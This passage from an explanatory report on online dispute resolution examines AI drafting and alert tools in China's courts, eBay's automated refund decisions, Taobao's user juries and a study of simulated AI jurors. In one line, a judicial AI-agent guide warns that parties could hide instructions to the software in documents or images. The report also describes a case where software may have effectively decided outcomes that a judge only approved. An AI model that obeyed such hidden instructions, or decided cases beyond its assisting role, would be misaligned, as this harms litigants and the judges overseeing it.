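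The court's 35 judges closed 25,333 cases that year, or about 724 each, which is roughly three every working day. They had 105 assistants and clerks, and some of the cases settled, but a judge working at that pace still has little time to check a draft.

Foreign media sometimes described this as robot justice. In 2019 the magazine RADII ran the headline "China Now Has AI-Powered Judges". *China's E-Justice Revolution* calls such reports misleading. The "virtual judge" in these stories was an on-screen guide to court procedure. The ten-second judgment that Fang saw demonstrated in Beijing was a draft for a judge to check and amend. Judges ran the hearings, weighed the evidence and decided the cases.

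### Alerts when a judge departs from similar cases

Courts throughout China, not only the internet courts, have software that compares a judge's case with earlier ones. The Supreme People's Court launched a national system in January 2018 because judges were deciding similar cases differently. Earlier judgments do not bind Chinese judges, but the court wanted to make searching for similar cases a duty.

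According to official media, 63.7 percent of the system's notifications were accurate overall, and 85.5 percent were accurate for the most common types of case. The system was unpopular with judges. In *How Technology is Changing Justice in China* (Li, Chen and Qiao, 2021), the law professor Benjamin Chen reports that judges told researchers the cases the software found were of the right general type but not close enough to help.

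Some tools also warn when a decision deviates from the usual one. The Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) endorses these warnings and lists them under court management, with tools for detecting irregularities and preventing corruption, rather than with those that help judges decide cases. This suggests that the warnings are meant for a judge's supervisors as well as the judge.

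A warning of this kind picks out rulings that differ from those in similar cases, whether or not they are wrong. Suppose a seller's standard refund terms break consumer law and 40 judges in a row overlook this. The forty-first notices and rules for the buyer. The software would flag her decision, the only correct one, and pass the other 40. In British Columbia's hot tub case, a tribunal member made a similar mistake by following a test from the tribunal's own earlier decisions. But if a judge has missed a well-settled rule, the same alert could spare the losing party an appeal, and it could also expose a judge who had taken a bribe.

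Which of these happens more often depends partly on what judges risk by ignoring a warning. Chinese judges are responsible for the quality of their cases for life, according to Yicai's *AI Takes Part in Over 600,000 Shenzhen Cases* (2026). A judge who follows the usual line has an easy defence if someone later questions her ruling. A court could test whether the warnings correct errors by recording how often judges change a draft after a warning and asking outside reviewers which version was right. There are no known results from such a test.

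### How many cases the courts receive

By October 31, 2019, the three courts had accepted 118,764 cases and concluded 88,401, according to China Justice Observer's *China's Supreme Court Issues a White Paper on Chinese Courts and Internet Judiciary*. Parties filed 96.8 percent of the cases online. In 2023 the courts handled 70,635 cases, the most recent combined figure found. ITBear's *Eighth Anniversary of the Beijing Internet Court* (2026) reports that the Beijing court alone had passed 280,000 cases by July 2026. That averages about 35,000 a year, close to the number in its first year.

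The internet courts handle a small share of China's cases. The Supreme People's Court (2026) counted 37.5 million trial and enforcement cases in all Chinese courts in 2025, more than 500 times the internet courts' total for 2023. Marketplaces also settle many disputes themselves, some with juries of users.

The official totals are also weak evidence of uptake, because people with a suitable dispute in one of the three cities generally have to use the internet court, just as most claimants in British Columbia have to use the tribunal. The totals also leave out how many defendants took part and how many people with a dispute never sued.

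Some groups, such as older people, seem to use the courts little. A profile of the Beijing court in *People's Court Daily* (2026) reports that it has taken just over 1,000 online consumer cases involving people over 60 since 2018, although the number has grown by an average of 23.5 percent a year. In one case, an old man living alone thought an app was paying him for small tasks, when it was charging his bank card. He managed to file only because his children helped him. A judge then phoned him, heard his account and persuaded the platform to refund 7,135.50 yuan.

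### Did the courts create more lawsuits?

In the conference paper *Online Courts and the Expansion of Litigation*, Huabing Li asks whether the internet courts drew in disputes that would otherwise have stayed out of court. Li starts from a standard economic model in which two parties compare what they expect from a trial with what they could get by settling.

In an invented example, a buyer has a claim of 1,000 yuan against a seller. The buyer thinks she has a 90 percent chance of winning, the seller thinks she has a 50 percent chance, and a lawsuit would cost each of them 250 yuan in money and time. The buyer expects to end up with 900 − 250 = 650 yuan, and the seller expects to lose 500 + 250 = 750 yuan. Any payment between 650 and 750 yuan suits both, so they settle.

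Now suppose an online court saves each side 100 yuan. The buyer expects 750 from a trial, and the seller expects to lose only 650. No payment satisfies both, and they go to court. In general, the parties litigate when

(*p*<sub>buyer</sub> − *p*<sub>seller</sub>) × *J* > *c*<sub>buyer</sub> + *c*<sub>seller</sub>,

where each *p* is that side's estimate of the buyer's chances, *J* is the sum at stake and each *c* is the cost of a lawsuit to that side. Here the left side is 400. The right side falls from 500 to 300.

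Cheaper procedures also help people whose claims were too small to be worth pursuing. With a claim of 200 yuan, the same buyer expects to win 180, which is less than the old cost of 250 but more than the new cost of 150. A rise in lawsuits can therefore mean that people who used to give up now get a hearing, or that people who used to settle now go to court, and the number of cases alone is not enough to tell which.

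To measure the rise, Li collected 114,118 published judgments in internet-related disputes from 2010 to 2020 and counted them by city and half-year. The three courts opened at different times, and 318 other cities in the data never got one. If the number of cases in Hangzhou, Beijing and Guangzhou followed the same trend as in the other cities until each court opened, and then rose faster, the court is the likely cause. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design.

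The number of cases rose more in the three cities with internet courts than elsewhere. Li estimates that an internet court added about 1,695 cases per half-year. Other statistical methods gave estimates between 1,078 and 1,506. When Li repeated the calculation 1,000 times with randomly chosen cities and dates, the estimates clustered around zero.

The increase was larger for procedural matters, such as withdrawn claims and objections to the court's jurisdiction (about 1,037 cases), than for substantive disputes (624). It was also larger for cases with lawyers (1,085) than for those without (582). Li attributes the first difference to online filing saving the most effort in the early stages, and the second to lawyers being able to spread the effort of learning the system over many cases. By this measure, lawyers benefited most from a court that people could use from their phones.

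#### How far to trust the estimate

The direction of the result is plausible, and the placebo tests support it. The size is less certain, because Li counted published judgments rather than cases. The dataset covers the entire country for eleven years, but it contains fewer judgments than the number of cases the three internet courts alone had accepted by October 2019. If these showcase courts published a larger share of their judgments than other courts did, part of the increase would come from their higher publication rate.

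Some cases may also have moved from elsewhere, although Li argues that this could not happen because each court serves only its own city. In 77.7 percent of Beijing's first-year cases, at least one party was outside Beijing. Some plaintiffs may have had a choice between a court near home and the new one, which they could use without travelling. Cases that moved this way would raise the count in Beijing and lower it in the comparison cities.

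Li also checked whether quality fell. Cases took about 13 percent less time after the courts opened (Li reports 14 percent, having converted the logarithm in the wrong direction). The appeal rate fell by 11 percentage points in the version with economic controls, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Li treats this as a sign of fairness, but a court that receives many claims that people then withdraw will have a lower appeal rate even if its judgments are no better.

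Finally, Li had a language model from Alibaba's cloud division grade 9,526 judgments for their reasoning, handling of facts and clarity. The courts' average score did not change significantly, but scores rose by 1.6 points in Hangzhou and fell by 5.7 in Beijing and 3.0 in Guangzhou, all statistically significant changes. Li suggests that Hangzhou, as the first internet court, was under more scrutiny. The model had only the text of each judgment, so it could give a high score to a well-written ruling based on the wrong facts.

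### Appeals

A party who loses in an internet court can appeal to the intermediate court in the same city or, for some kinds of dispute, to a specialised court. China IP Law Update's *China's Supreme People's Court Strips Internet Courts of Jurisdiction Over AI Copyright Cases* translates the current rules. In Beijing the file goes to the appeal court electronically, but different judges decide the appeal.

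The Beijing court announced that the parties chose not to appeal in 98.3 percent of its first-year cases. The Supreme People's Court gave a similar figure for all three courts and took it as a sign of wide acceptance. Satisfaction may well be part of the explanation, but the figure would be much the same if people thought an appeal over a small sum was not worth the trouble.

The meaning of the 98.3 percent figure also depends on which cases the court counted. If it refers to all 25,333 closed cases, there were about 430 appeals. Many of the closed cases may have ended in a settlement or withdrawal, which leaves nothing to appeal. In Li's national data, only about a third of the published documents dealt with the substance of a dispute. If the same were true of Beijing's cases, the appeal rate among cases decided on their substance would be about 5 percent rather than 1.7 percent.

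Such a low appeal rate is also not unusual for China. Parties appealed 2.88 percent of first-instance civil and commercial cases nationwide in 2025 (Feng 2026, *Chinese Courts Concluded 6.536 Million First-Instance Civil and Commercial Cases in 2025*), though the two figures cover different years and mixes of cases.

Figures on how often appeal courts reversed the internet courts would help a little, but none have come to light. CGTN reports, citing official data, that the three courts had lower rates of reversals and of cases sent back for a new decision than traditional courts, but it doesn't give the rates. Some appeal rulings have been published, and researchers have collected some of these in the AppealCase dataset.

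Beijing's test-case method makes appeals more important. When many people have the same dispute with a platform, a judge decides one case, and the court then resolves the others in bulk through mediation or a fast procedure. A platform's lawyer told *People's Court Daily* that this was quicker and cheaper than defending similar cases repeatedly. It probably saves users trouble too. But if the judge gets the test case wrong and nobody appeals, the mistake is repeated in hundreds of settlements that no higher court will review. An AI adjudicator that applied one human ruling to a batch of claims would create the same problem.

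### Who can check the courts

The judges answer mainly to their superiors. Officials at the Supreme People's Court can watch a live hearing in any courtroom in the country. That court reports to the national legislature, and in its 2026 report it affirmed the "absolute leadership" of the Communist Party. In Bovens's terms, the judges have a forum that can question them and impose consequences. But that forum is not independent of the government, which matters because the internet courts also hear claims against the agencies that regulate the internet.

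Outsiders depend on published judgments, and these have become scarcer. The national website, China Judgments Online, added 19.2 million documents in 2020. Yicai gives the later figures:

| Year | Documents published, in millions |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 19.2 |
| 2021 | 14.9 |
| 2022 | 10.4 |
| 2023 | 5.0 |
| 2024 | 9.7 |
| 2025 | 11.0 |

In January 2024 the courts also opened a separate database that only their own staff can search. Publication of judgments has since partly recovered, but in 2025 it was still more than 40 percent below its 2020 level, even though the courts were handling more cases than in 2024. Court staff can now learn from judgments that the public cannot see, and software trained on the internal database might too.

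Published judgments have let the public hold courts to account in a way that official statistics do not. The law professor Shitong Qiao recounts that after a scandal over a woman in Xuzhou, people searched the judgments website for cases of kidnapped women and found hundreds with light sentences. Benjamin Chen adds that cases on sensitive topics sometimes disappear from the databases.

#### Technology firms as suppliers and litigants

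The internet courts sit in the home cities of China's technology companies and use their products. The Hangzhou court relies on Gongdao Network Technology, an Alibaba subsidiary. According to *China's E-Justice Revolution*, Alibaba is a party to most of the online disputes the court resolves. The Hangzhou court built its blockchain with Alibaba, the Beijing court with Baidu and the Guangzhou court with JD.com.

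The article reports public doubts about impartiality but no case in which a supplier influenced a result. A supplier could still gain an advantage without influencing judgments, by learning from the system how other litigants present their cases or by designing forms that suit the records it already keeps. The 2025 rules also allow parties to agree on an internet court with a real connection to their dispute. A platform that supplies a court's technology could therefore name that court in its terms of use, within the limits that Chinese law sets on standard clauses.

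One check would be to compare how often Alibaba wins similar cases in Hangzhou and in courts that use other suppliers. This would require courts to publish nearly all their judgments, and the cases might still differ.

The courts have ruled against platforms. In one Beijing case, a platform barred a user from posting after its software mistook his own short essay for AI-generated text. The court held that the platform had to justify the logic of its algorithm and its standards for reviewing the result, and ordered it to restore the essay and delete the penalty from its records. The Supreme People's Court's opinion on judicial AI also requires the software to be open to examination by "relevant authoritative entities", but does not expressly give a losing party the right to see what the software drafted or flagged.

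### What people make of it

Zhiyu Li and Benjamin Chen surveyed about 1,000 Chinese internet users and interviewed more than 100 people seeking legal aid. They studied how court technology affects people's view of the law, and did not test whether the technology works. More than half of the internet users had heard that courts publish judgments online. Most of the legal aid seekers said they would believe a human expert over a machine if the two disagreed. The minority who preferred the machine thought it was less prejudiced, and some worried about the cost of a lawyer.

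Li and Chen pay particular attention to machines in courthouse lobbies that estimate a person's chance of winning a lawsuit, how much money and time it would take, and how it could damage relationships. The estimate looks scientific and can steer people toward mediation. Li and Chen think this may be gentler than the pressure judges used to apply when they were under orders to get cases settled. But a wrong estimate, like a wrong answer from British Columbia's Solution Explorer, can lead someone to give up a good claim with no decision to challenge.

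They also suspect that the technology weakens lawyers, who can bring together people with the same complaint and press for a change in the law. When everyone files alone by phone, perhaps nobody notices that many people have the same problem. Qiao was not fully persuaded, and Chen conceded that it was not happening on a massive scale.

The survey predates today's language models, but trust does not seem to have grown much. In a 2025 poll of Chinese internet users that Yicai cites, fewer than one in five were willing to trust language models in the justice system.

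### AI may assist but not decide

The 2022 opinion lets courts use AI at almost every stage. AI can review evidence, suggest relevant laws, draft documents, separate simple cases from complex ones and predict results for people who are thinking of suing. It may not replace the judge's decision, however advanced the technology becomes. Its output is for reference only, users may decline its help, and the person who decides remains responsible. The opinion is a court policy, and China has no dedicated law on AI in criminal proceedings, according to the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford. Nor does China require training for people who use AI in those proceedings.

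The internet courts' early drafting tools mostly filled in templates, which made the rule easy to follow. Language models can also write the reasoning. In June 2024 Shenzhen's courts, which are not internet courts, introduced a system built around a language model. Eleven judges had worked full-time on the system, which summarises the facts, identifies what the parties disagree about, suggests questions for the hearing and drafts the reasons for the judgment. Within two years judges had used it in more than 600,000 cases. By September 2026 its functions were part of the national court platform and were being tested in 23 courts in 11 provinces, according to Baixing Guanzhu's *Shenzhen Builds the World's First AI-Assisted Trial System* (2026).

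Liu Zhuang, a law professor at the University of Hong Kong who has followed the project closely, told Yicai that judges reach a preliminary decision before the model drafts reasons for it, and then revise the draft. This order protects judges from being swayed by the model's reasons, but protects them less from being influenced by its summary of the facts, which they may read before deciding.

Liu worries that the model will produce a tidy argument for whatever the judge has already decided. Judges who write their own reasons sometimes discover that those reasons don't hold up, and they may lose that chance if the model writes for them. He calls this an echo of bias and says there is not yet enough evidence to confirm it. He still thinks the system's benefits far outweigh its risks, partly because many judges would otherwise use commercial chatbots in private.

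Judges who handle small loan cases showed little interest in the system because such cases need hardly any reasoning. This casts some doubt on the idea that AI drafting will help most with small, repetitive claims. Most of the work in those cases may be serving notices and finding out whether the defendant received them.

Not every court follows Shenzhen's order. CGTN describes a judge in Kunshan, in eastern China, who produced more than 70 percent of a draft judgment with a single click after a hearing. She said the style needed work but "the reasoning and outcome are highly satisfactory". If the software proposed the outcome, it acted as an AI adjudicator that drafts judgments for a person to approve. The judge kept the formal power to decide, as the 2022 opinion requires, but she may have only approved the outcome the software proposed.

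The newer *Guide to the Use of AI Agents in the Judicial Field* (Meng and Liu, 2026) would forbid this. It was drafted for a group that included Shenzhen's intermediate court and several research institutions. Liu, the scholar who assessed the system for Yicai, is therefore not a detached observer. The guide concerns AI agents, programs that plan and carry out a task in several steps, which Shenzhen added to its system in 2026. Under the guide, courts should not give agents any power to decide, the software should block requests for a suggested judgment or a one-click conclusion, and a person must confirm every key step. The guide also warns that a party could hide instructions to the software in a document or image, and it bars agents in principle from working directly on raw case files.

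The guide is advice that courts elsewhere need not follow. The Supreme People's Court issued a further opinion on AI in September 2026, but according to the Supreme People's Court Monitor's *The Evolving Relationship Between the National People's Congress…* (2026), that opinion deals with lawsuits about AI rather than judges' use of it.

The guide requires a complete log of what an agent does, which could make the rule against AI decisions easier to test. If a court kept each draft with its log and compared it with the final judgment, it could count how often judges changed the reasons or the result. The count would also need an outside check, because a judge who changed nothing in 700 cases a year might have had excellent drafts or might have stopped reading them.

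## eBay and other marketplaces that decide their users' disputes

eBay's private dispute system is far more automated than British Columbia's tribunal or China's internet courts. Its software closes millions of cases without a person looking at them.

### From one mediator to the Resolution Center

In March 1999 Ethan Katsh, a professor at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, began a pilot with eBay. eBay linked to his mediation centre from an obscure help page, and about 200 disputes arrived in two weeks. One mediator handled them by email. Katsh recalls in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *The Evolution of ODR* that he ended the pilot early because the work was overwhelming.

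The pilot grew into a company, SquareTrade. Rule (2017) reports in *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* that SquareTrade's mediators resolved several million eBay disputes over feedback, the public ratings that buyers and sellers give each other. As an outside firm, SquareTrade could not handle many other kinds of dispute. So in 2003, a year after buying the payment service PayPal, eBay began to build its own system and hired Rule to run it.

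Rule's team worked out that even 1,000 mediators could not get through the caseload, so they automated as much as they could. They also changed the vocabulary, so that a buyer whose parcel was late opened an "Item Not Received" dispute instead of having to file a "fraud alert". The "deadbeat bidder" process became "Unpaid Item", partly because some bidders had good reason not to pay, for example when a seller raised the shipping price after the auction. A single page showed users all their disputes and later became the Resolution Center.

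### A parcel that never arrives

eBay's Money Back Guarantee excludes services, so the painter could not have used it to collect her 400 dollars. Suppose instead that she buys a used paint sprayer there for 80 dollars and it never arrives. Under the 2014 rules that Del Duca and colleagues describe, she has 30 days from the actual or estimated delivery date to open a case.

The buyer describes the problem by choosing from a series of options, and software turns her choices into a neutral complaint. She can't write in her own words because eBay's data showed that an angry first message usually spoiled the rest of the conversation. The seller can reply in his own words because he wants to avoid a bad rating and so is more likely to be polite.

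If the painter and the seller have not settled within three business days, she can ask eBay to decide and should hear back within 48 hours. Del Duca and colleagues describe a customer support team that made these decisions. By 2015 software was making some of them, as eBay confirmed in *Computers rule on some eBay UK disputes*, an article on the trade news site ChannelX. ChannelX thought software could easily judge whether a seller had recorded an item as sent or provided tracking. A simple rule might refund the painter if there was no tracking number, reject her claim if the carrier had recorded a delivery, and send everything else to a person. eBay's statement did not include its actual criteria. Even a good tracking record can show only that a parcel arrived, not that the sprayer was in it.

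If the painter wins, she gets back the price and the original shipping cost, but nothing for a job she lost because she had no sprayer. Del Duca and colleagues give a more serious example, in which a phone's faulty battery sets fire to the buyer's home and burns his family. On eBay he could recover only the price of the phone and would have to go to court for the rest. This limit makes automation much easier because nobody has to estimate a loss. A seller who disagrees with the result can appeal, and ChannelX understood that people handled the appeals.

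### Where the 60 million comes from

Writers on online courts often repeat that eBay settles 60 million disputes a year, 90 percent of them without human involvement, and they usually credit both figures to Rule. In 2012, Rule wrote in *Quantifying the Economic Benefits of Effective Redress* that his team's systems handled more than 60 million disputes a year, but he gave no source. Del Duca and colleagues, who include Rule, repeated the 60 million figure in 2014, and Rule used it again in 2017, citing a 2015 BBC story. Kwan, Yang and Zhang attribute it to eBay in *Crowd-judging on Two-sided Platforms*, but they cite Del Duca and colleagues.

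Rule saw eBay's internal data until 2011, so he was in a position to know how many disputes it handled. He later co-founded Modria, which sold dispute software, and similar software eventually reached the courts. The figure of 60 million disputes a year is best treated as a rough estimate for about 2010. Del Duca and colleagues say that disputes were rising along with transactions, which grew by about 13 percent a year. At that rate, 60 million disputes in 2012 would have become about 110 million by 2017, but the published figure never changed.

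The figure of 60 million disputes also fits poorly with Rule's other numbers. He says that about 1 percent of purchases lead to a problem and that eBay sold more than $80 billion of goods a year. Sixty million disputes would imply 6 billion purchases averaging about $13 each, but the average dispute concerned about $100.

Part of the explanation may be what eBay counted as a dispute. Tens of millions of the cases each year concerned unpaid auction bids. The seller reported the bid, and the buyer had seven days to say that he had paid, would pay now or did not want to pay. Whatever he answered, the seller could end the exchange and give him a "strike". Software suspended buyers who got too many strikes in a short time. The seller stood to lose only eBay's fee, usually 1 or 2 percent of the price. Many of these cases were closer to payment reminders than to lawsuits, and no person or program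 judged whether the buyer had a good excuse.

None of the three articles contains the 90 percent figure, but they do show how eBay could have reached it. By the 2014 account, people stepped in tens of thousands of times in tens of millions of unpaid-bid cases, or about once in a thousand. If, for example, 40 million of the 60 million disputes were of this kind, and buyers and sellers settled 14 million of the rest between themselves, eBay's staff would decide the remaining 6 million. The company could then truthfully say that 90 percent of disputes needed no employee, even though software had not ruled on any contested refunds.

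eBay does not appear to have published a newer total, or a count of the refund claims that software decides. Marketplaces can publish data on disputes, as Etsy, which sells mainly handmade goods, did in its first transparency report in 2015. EcommerceBytes reported that more than 6 percent of Etsy's sellers had faced a dispute.

### Why buyers complain and sellers answer

*Creating Trust and Satisfaction Online* (Edwards and Theunissen, 2007) gives one of the few estimates of what share of people with a problem use a marketplace's dispute process. It surveyed about 400 British and Irish eBay users in the winter of 2005–06. Of the 235 who reported a problem, 160 had used one of eBay's formal processes. The true share was probably lower, because many respondents came from eBay chat rooms and user groups, where experienced users gather.

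Over half of those who did not use a process had contacted the other side instead. About a fifth thought a dispute would cost more than the item was worth, and a similar share could not be bothered or did not know the processes existed. Only four buyers took their case to SquareTrade, although filing there was free.

The location of the complaint form probably explains some of that difference. eBay's form was on the site where the buyer had made the purchase, and eBay already knew the item, the price and the seller. SquareTrade was a separate company, just as the European Union's later platform was a separate website. eBay's process was also free throughout. Rule points out that hardly anyone will pay 30 dollars to resolve a 50-dollar dispute. eBay covered the cost, and its internal analysis found that it more than recovered the money through fewer customer service calls and more sales.

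Buyers use eBay's dispute process because it is convenient, but sellers respond because eBay can take their money. At the time of the survey, a seller could often ignore a complaint if the buyer had not paid through PayPal. If the seller did not respond within ten days, eBay closed the case and left the buyer to try SquareTrade, the police or a consumer advice office. Among buyers who had used eBay's processes, almost 40 percent got their money back and 36 percent got no satisfactory result.

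By 2014 a seller could no longer stop a case by not responding. The buyer could escalate it after three business days, and eBay could order a refund. eBay's guarantee covered only purchases made through approved payment methods, and eBay ran the process with PayPal, which could reverse a payment. Sellers had to accept the guarantee to stay on the site. eBay could also restrict or suspend the accounts of buyers or sellers.

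In British Columbia, the painter could win her case and still have to pursue her customer for the money. On eBay, she would get her refund. But because eBay controls the payment, it can enforce a wrong decision as easily as a right one. If the sprayer had arrived, the seller would lose 80 dollars and have to try to recover it.

### Do disputes make buyers loyal?

eBay's executives wanted proof that dispute resolution made money. Rule did not trust satisfaction surveys, because users who won said they were satisfied and users who lost said they were not. Some threatened to close their accounts and were back two days later. He decided to study what buyers did instead.

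His team chose one month and took many hundreds of thousands of buyer accounts that were active in it. They separated the buyers who had filed a dispute that month from those who had not, and calculated an activity ratio for each account:

activity ratio = payments in the three months after ÷ payments in the three months before.

A buyer who spent 300 dollars before a dispute and 342 dollars after it would have a ratio of 114 percent. Rule expected buyers to spend more after winning a dispute and less after losing one.

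| Buyers | Activity ratio |
|---|---|
| Filed no dispute | about 108% |
| Filed a dispute, all outcomes | about 114% |
| Settled by agreement with the seller | about 117% |
| Won the claim | about 114% |
| Lost the claim | above 108%, but below winners |
| Waited more than six weeks | below 108% |

Even buyers who lost their disputes increased their spending more than buyers who had never complained. The only exception was buyers whose cases were slow, who held less than 1 percent of the accounts. Rule concluded that buyers would rather lose quickly than wait. The gain was largest after a buyer's first dispute, and it disappeared among buyers who had gone to their card issuer instead.

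Rule called the study a backward-looking A/B test, but in an A/B test the experimenter assigns people to groups at random, and nobody assigned these buyers to have a dispute. Someone who has just taken up restoring furniture may buy ten things in a month. She has ten times as many chances of a bad purchase as someone who buys one thing, and she will probably keep buying however eBay treats her complaint. Cases that drag on may also involve worse sellers or larger losses, which may have driven those buyers away instead of the delay. eBay could have tested the effect of delay by speeding up a random half of its cases.

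Edwards and Theunissen had already doubted that dispute resolution explained eBay's appeal. More than nine in ten of their respondents were satisfied with most of their eBay purchases, but fewer than half of those who rated eBay's handling of disputes were satisfied with it. Respondents were just as satisfied with online shopping in general, including on sites that offered less help.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would have measured buyers' loyalty, not whether eBay decided their disputes correctly. Suppose eBay paid 100 refund claims, 20 of which were false. All 100 buyers might come back and spend more, while 20 honest sellers lost their money. Rule's study followed only buyers, so it could not measure those losses. It would also miss mistakes against buyers, since a buyer who wrongly lost might spend more too. Rule saw this weakness in satisfaction scores, which eBay could raise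 for a while just by paying more claims.

### How eBay corrects mistakes

An eBay buyer who thought he did not deserve a strike for an unpaid bid could fill in an appeal form. He did not know that software granted every first appeal. First appeals made up 98 percent of the total, and a person read only the rest. Nobody checked whether the strikes in first appeals were deserved, so the 98 percent reversal rate, which would be a scandal in a court, does not show how many strikes were wrong. The policy kept a single unfair strike from doing much harm, but it also forgave people who had bid as a joke.

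eBay was better at removing the causes of disputes. Rule's team noticed that buyers and sellers often argued over who should pay to send an item back. They had the form for new listings changed so that sellers stated their return terms in more detail and buyers saw them before paying. Disputes about returns fell by almost 30 percent in the next quarter. A court that noticed the same pattern could not redesign the shop.

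eBay brought in outsiders for one kind of complaint. Car dealers said some buyers threatened them with a bad rating unless they gave them something extra. A dealer might sell only ten cars a month, so one bad rating stayed on his front page for a long time and could cost him thousands of dollars. In response to complaints in 2005, eBay created the Independent Feedback Review, in which a neutral reviewer from one of three outside organisations decided whether a rating was fair.

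eBay modelled its review of contested ratings on ICANN's process for domain names. In ICANN's process, the complainant picks the organisation that hears the case and so tends to choose one that favours complainants. eBay instead assigned cases to three organisations in turn. A $130 filing fee discouraged sellers from contesting every bad rating. *Online Dispute Resolution and the UDRP* (Rule, 2009) reports that the seller had to show "clearly and convincingly" that, for example, the rating was inaccurate or the buyer had tried to extract too much. If the seller won, the rating no longer counted toward the seller's score, but the comment stayed up with a note. The review covered only ratings, so sellers could not use it to challenge a refund.

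A buyer can also go outside eBay and ask her card issuer to reverse the payment (a chargeback), but eBay's guarantee does not cover a claim that she is also pursuing elsewhere. Sellers have no similar recourse through a bank.

#### Does eBay favour buyers?

Many sellers think eBay favors buyers. In December 2015 EcommerceBytes reported complaints that eBay sided with buyers when parcels were damaged in shipping. Sellers commenting on a ChannelX article said that eBay ruled for the buyer within a minute of an escalation, too quickly for anyone to have read the messages. One wrote that an eBay employee had assured him he would win, but that the buyer won within minutes, kept the goods and left a negative rating.

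Such comments are weak evidence, because sellers who won had little reason to comment. eBay had told ChannelX for the article that its algorithms followed the same process as its staff and would reach the same outcome, "based on the merit of the individual case". That addresses the worry that software is worse than people, but not the charge of bias, because staff and software will both favour buyers if the rules they follow do.

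Some of eBay's favoring of buyers was deliberate. Rule saw sellers as repeat players with more resources, and thought a fair system should compensate for this. FindLaw's *eBay's Decision to Take Away Sellers' Ability to Rate Buyers* explains that eBay also stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings because sellers had used them to retaliate. In 2009 Rule presented eBay as a neutral third party that bought and sold nothing. By 2017 he conceded that it was "rarely seen as an impartial figure", because its fees, search results and suspensions could determine whether a seller succeeded or failed.

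eBay could address the charge by publishing how often each side wins each type of case and letting outsiders decide a random sample again. No such figures have come to light, and neither have published reasons for its refund decisions. In British Columbia's hot tub case, the strata corporation could read the tribunal's reasoning and attack it in court. A seller on eBay cannot look up how the company decided similar cases, so he has little chance of showing that it misapplied its own rules.

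### Juries of users

Some marketplaces let their users decide disputes. In October 2008, eBay's Indian site opened a Community Court, where sellers could contest ratings they thought unfair. ChannelX's *eBay India launch Community Court for feedback* (2008) describes a panel of 21 randomly selected members, 11 of whom had to agree before eBay removed a rating. There was no further appeal.

Both buyers and sellers complained about eBay's Community Court. A seller wrote in *No use of Community Court at all. Ebay needs to recheck* (2009) that the jury had let a rating stand although the buyer never replied. The jury did not automatically rule against a party who stayed silent, which is arguably a point in its favour. In *EBAY COMMUNITY COURT IS CHEATING CUSTOMERS* (2010), a buyer objected that eBay had promised a result in ten days and sent one within hours. The notice reported that 51 percent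 had voted to remove his rating. That is impossible with a jury of 21, since 11 votes are 52 percent, so the panel may have changed in size. eBay revamped the court and renamed it the Community Review Forum in January 2011, according to eBay India's *Community Court Changes* (2010). There is no known data on the court's accuracy.

#### Taobao's public jury

Far more is known about Taobao, the Chinese marketplace owned by Alibaba. Liu and Weingast (2019) argue that Taobao had to create its own rules on contracts, fraud and disputes because the state had not provided adequate ones, and that the central government seems to have accepted this. In 2012 Alibaba set up a public jury, which had decided 16 million cases by the end of 2018, including some about abusive reviews and exaggerated advertising.

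If a seller refused a refund, the buyer could take the case to Taobao's staff or to the jury. Jurors needed a year's membership and a good credit history, and had to pass an exam. They saw the evidence without the parties' names and voted independently. They earned points for each case whether or not they agreed with the majority. Alizila's *How Taobao Is Crowdsourcing Justice in Online Shopping Disputes* quotes a 28-year-old office worker who judged more than a dozen cases in an evening and said that serving as a juror taught him rules he could use if he opened his own shop. Taobao enforced the verdicts by freezing the payment or taking money from the seller's deposit.

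Kwan and colleagues studied 618,329 of these refund disputes, decided between June 2016 and February 2018. For part of that time, the first side to get seven votes won, and the median case took 73 minutes. When a side needed 16 votes to win, the median case took 22 hours. Taobao's own staff usually needed three to four days.

Sellers suspected that the juries favoured buyers, because 80 percent of jurors were buyers. Taobao distributed cases more or less at random, so the researchers could compare how buyers and sellers voted on the same case. Jurors who were sellers were about 4 percentage points more likely than buyers to vote for the seller. Since sellers received about 40 percent of votes, this is a relative increase of about a tenth. The gap was as large as 23 points among beginners but nearly disappeared with experience.

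The top 1 percent of Taobao's jurors cast more than 70 percent of the votes, and half of all votes came from people who had each decided over 10,000 cases. The jury was therefore closer to a small group of volunteer judges than to a cross-section of users. In simulations, the bias changed the outcome of at most 2 percent of cases. Larger panels did little to reduce its effect because they brought in more beginners. Sending close cases to experienced jurors reduced it by 40 percent or more.

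Two percent of the cases in the study is still about 12,000, and parties appealed fewer than 100 verdicts. Even if every appeal had concerned a biased verdict and succeeded, more than 99 percent of the biased verdicts could have stood. The number of wrong verdicts is unknown because the researchers had no correct answers to compare the verdicts with. They measured only one bias and would have missed any mistake that buyers and sellers tended to make alike.

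#### Simulated jurors

According to Sixth Tone, Taobao's main site was using the jury widely by 2020, and Alibaba's second-hand market Xianyu now often uses it. Xianyu's panels have 17 volunteers. *CyberJurors* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses 6,000 cases from an unnamed platform that also has 17 jurors per case. Sellers won 62.6 percent of these cases, although buyers had submitted more than twice as much evidence. Finding enough jurors took several days per case, so the researchers tested whether AI could replace them.

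Seventeen simulated jurors with different personalities could discuss each case for up to three rounds and received guidelines drawn from earlier verdicts. The simulated jury agreed with the human majority in 73 percent of cases. The best single model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, agreed in 64 percent. Always choosing the seller would have matched the majority in about 63 percent.

The models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But a higher score would only show that the software predicts volunteers' votes more accurately. If volunteers tend to believe the wrong side in some type of dispute, software that predicted their votes perfectly would repeat their mistake in every such case and decide each one much faster.

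## Consumer platforms in the European Union and Brazil

Sellers on eBay answer complaints because eBay controls the payment. A government that opens a complaint website for a whole economy does not control the payments, so it has to decide what to require of companies. The European Union made online traders link to its complaint platform but let them ignore the complaints. Brazil lets most companies choose whether to join its platform and publishes how well participants perform. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, social media companies must cooperate with certified private dispute bodies and pay their fees, but do not have to follow their decisions.

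### The EU platform that traders could ignore

The EU's Online Dispute Resolution platform opened in 2016 in all EU languages, according to ECC Netherlands' *ODR platform to shut down on 19 July 2025* (2025). Suppose the painter lived in Belgium and ordered an 80-euro paint sprayer from a Spanish web shop, but it never arrived. She could follow a link on the shop's website to the platform and fill in a complaint form. The platform then asked the shop to agree to use an approved dispute body. If the shop agreed, the platform, which did not decide disputes itself, passed the case to that body.

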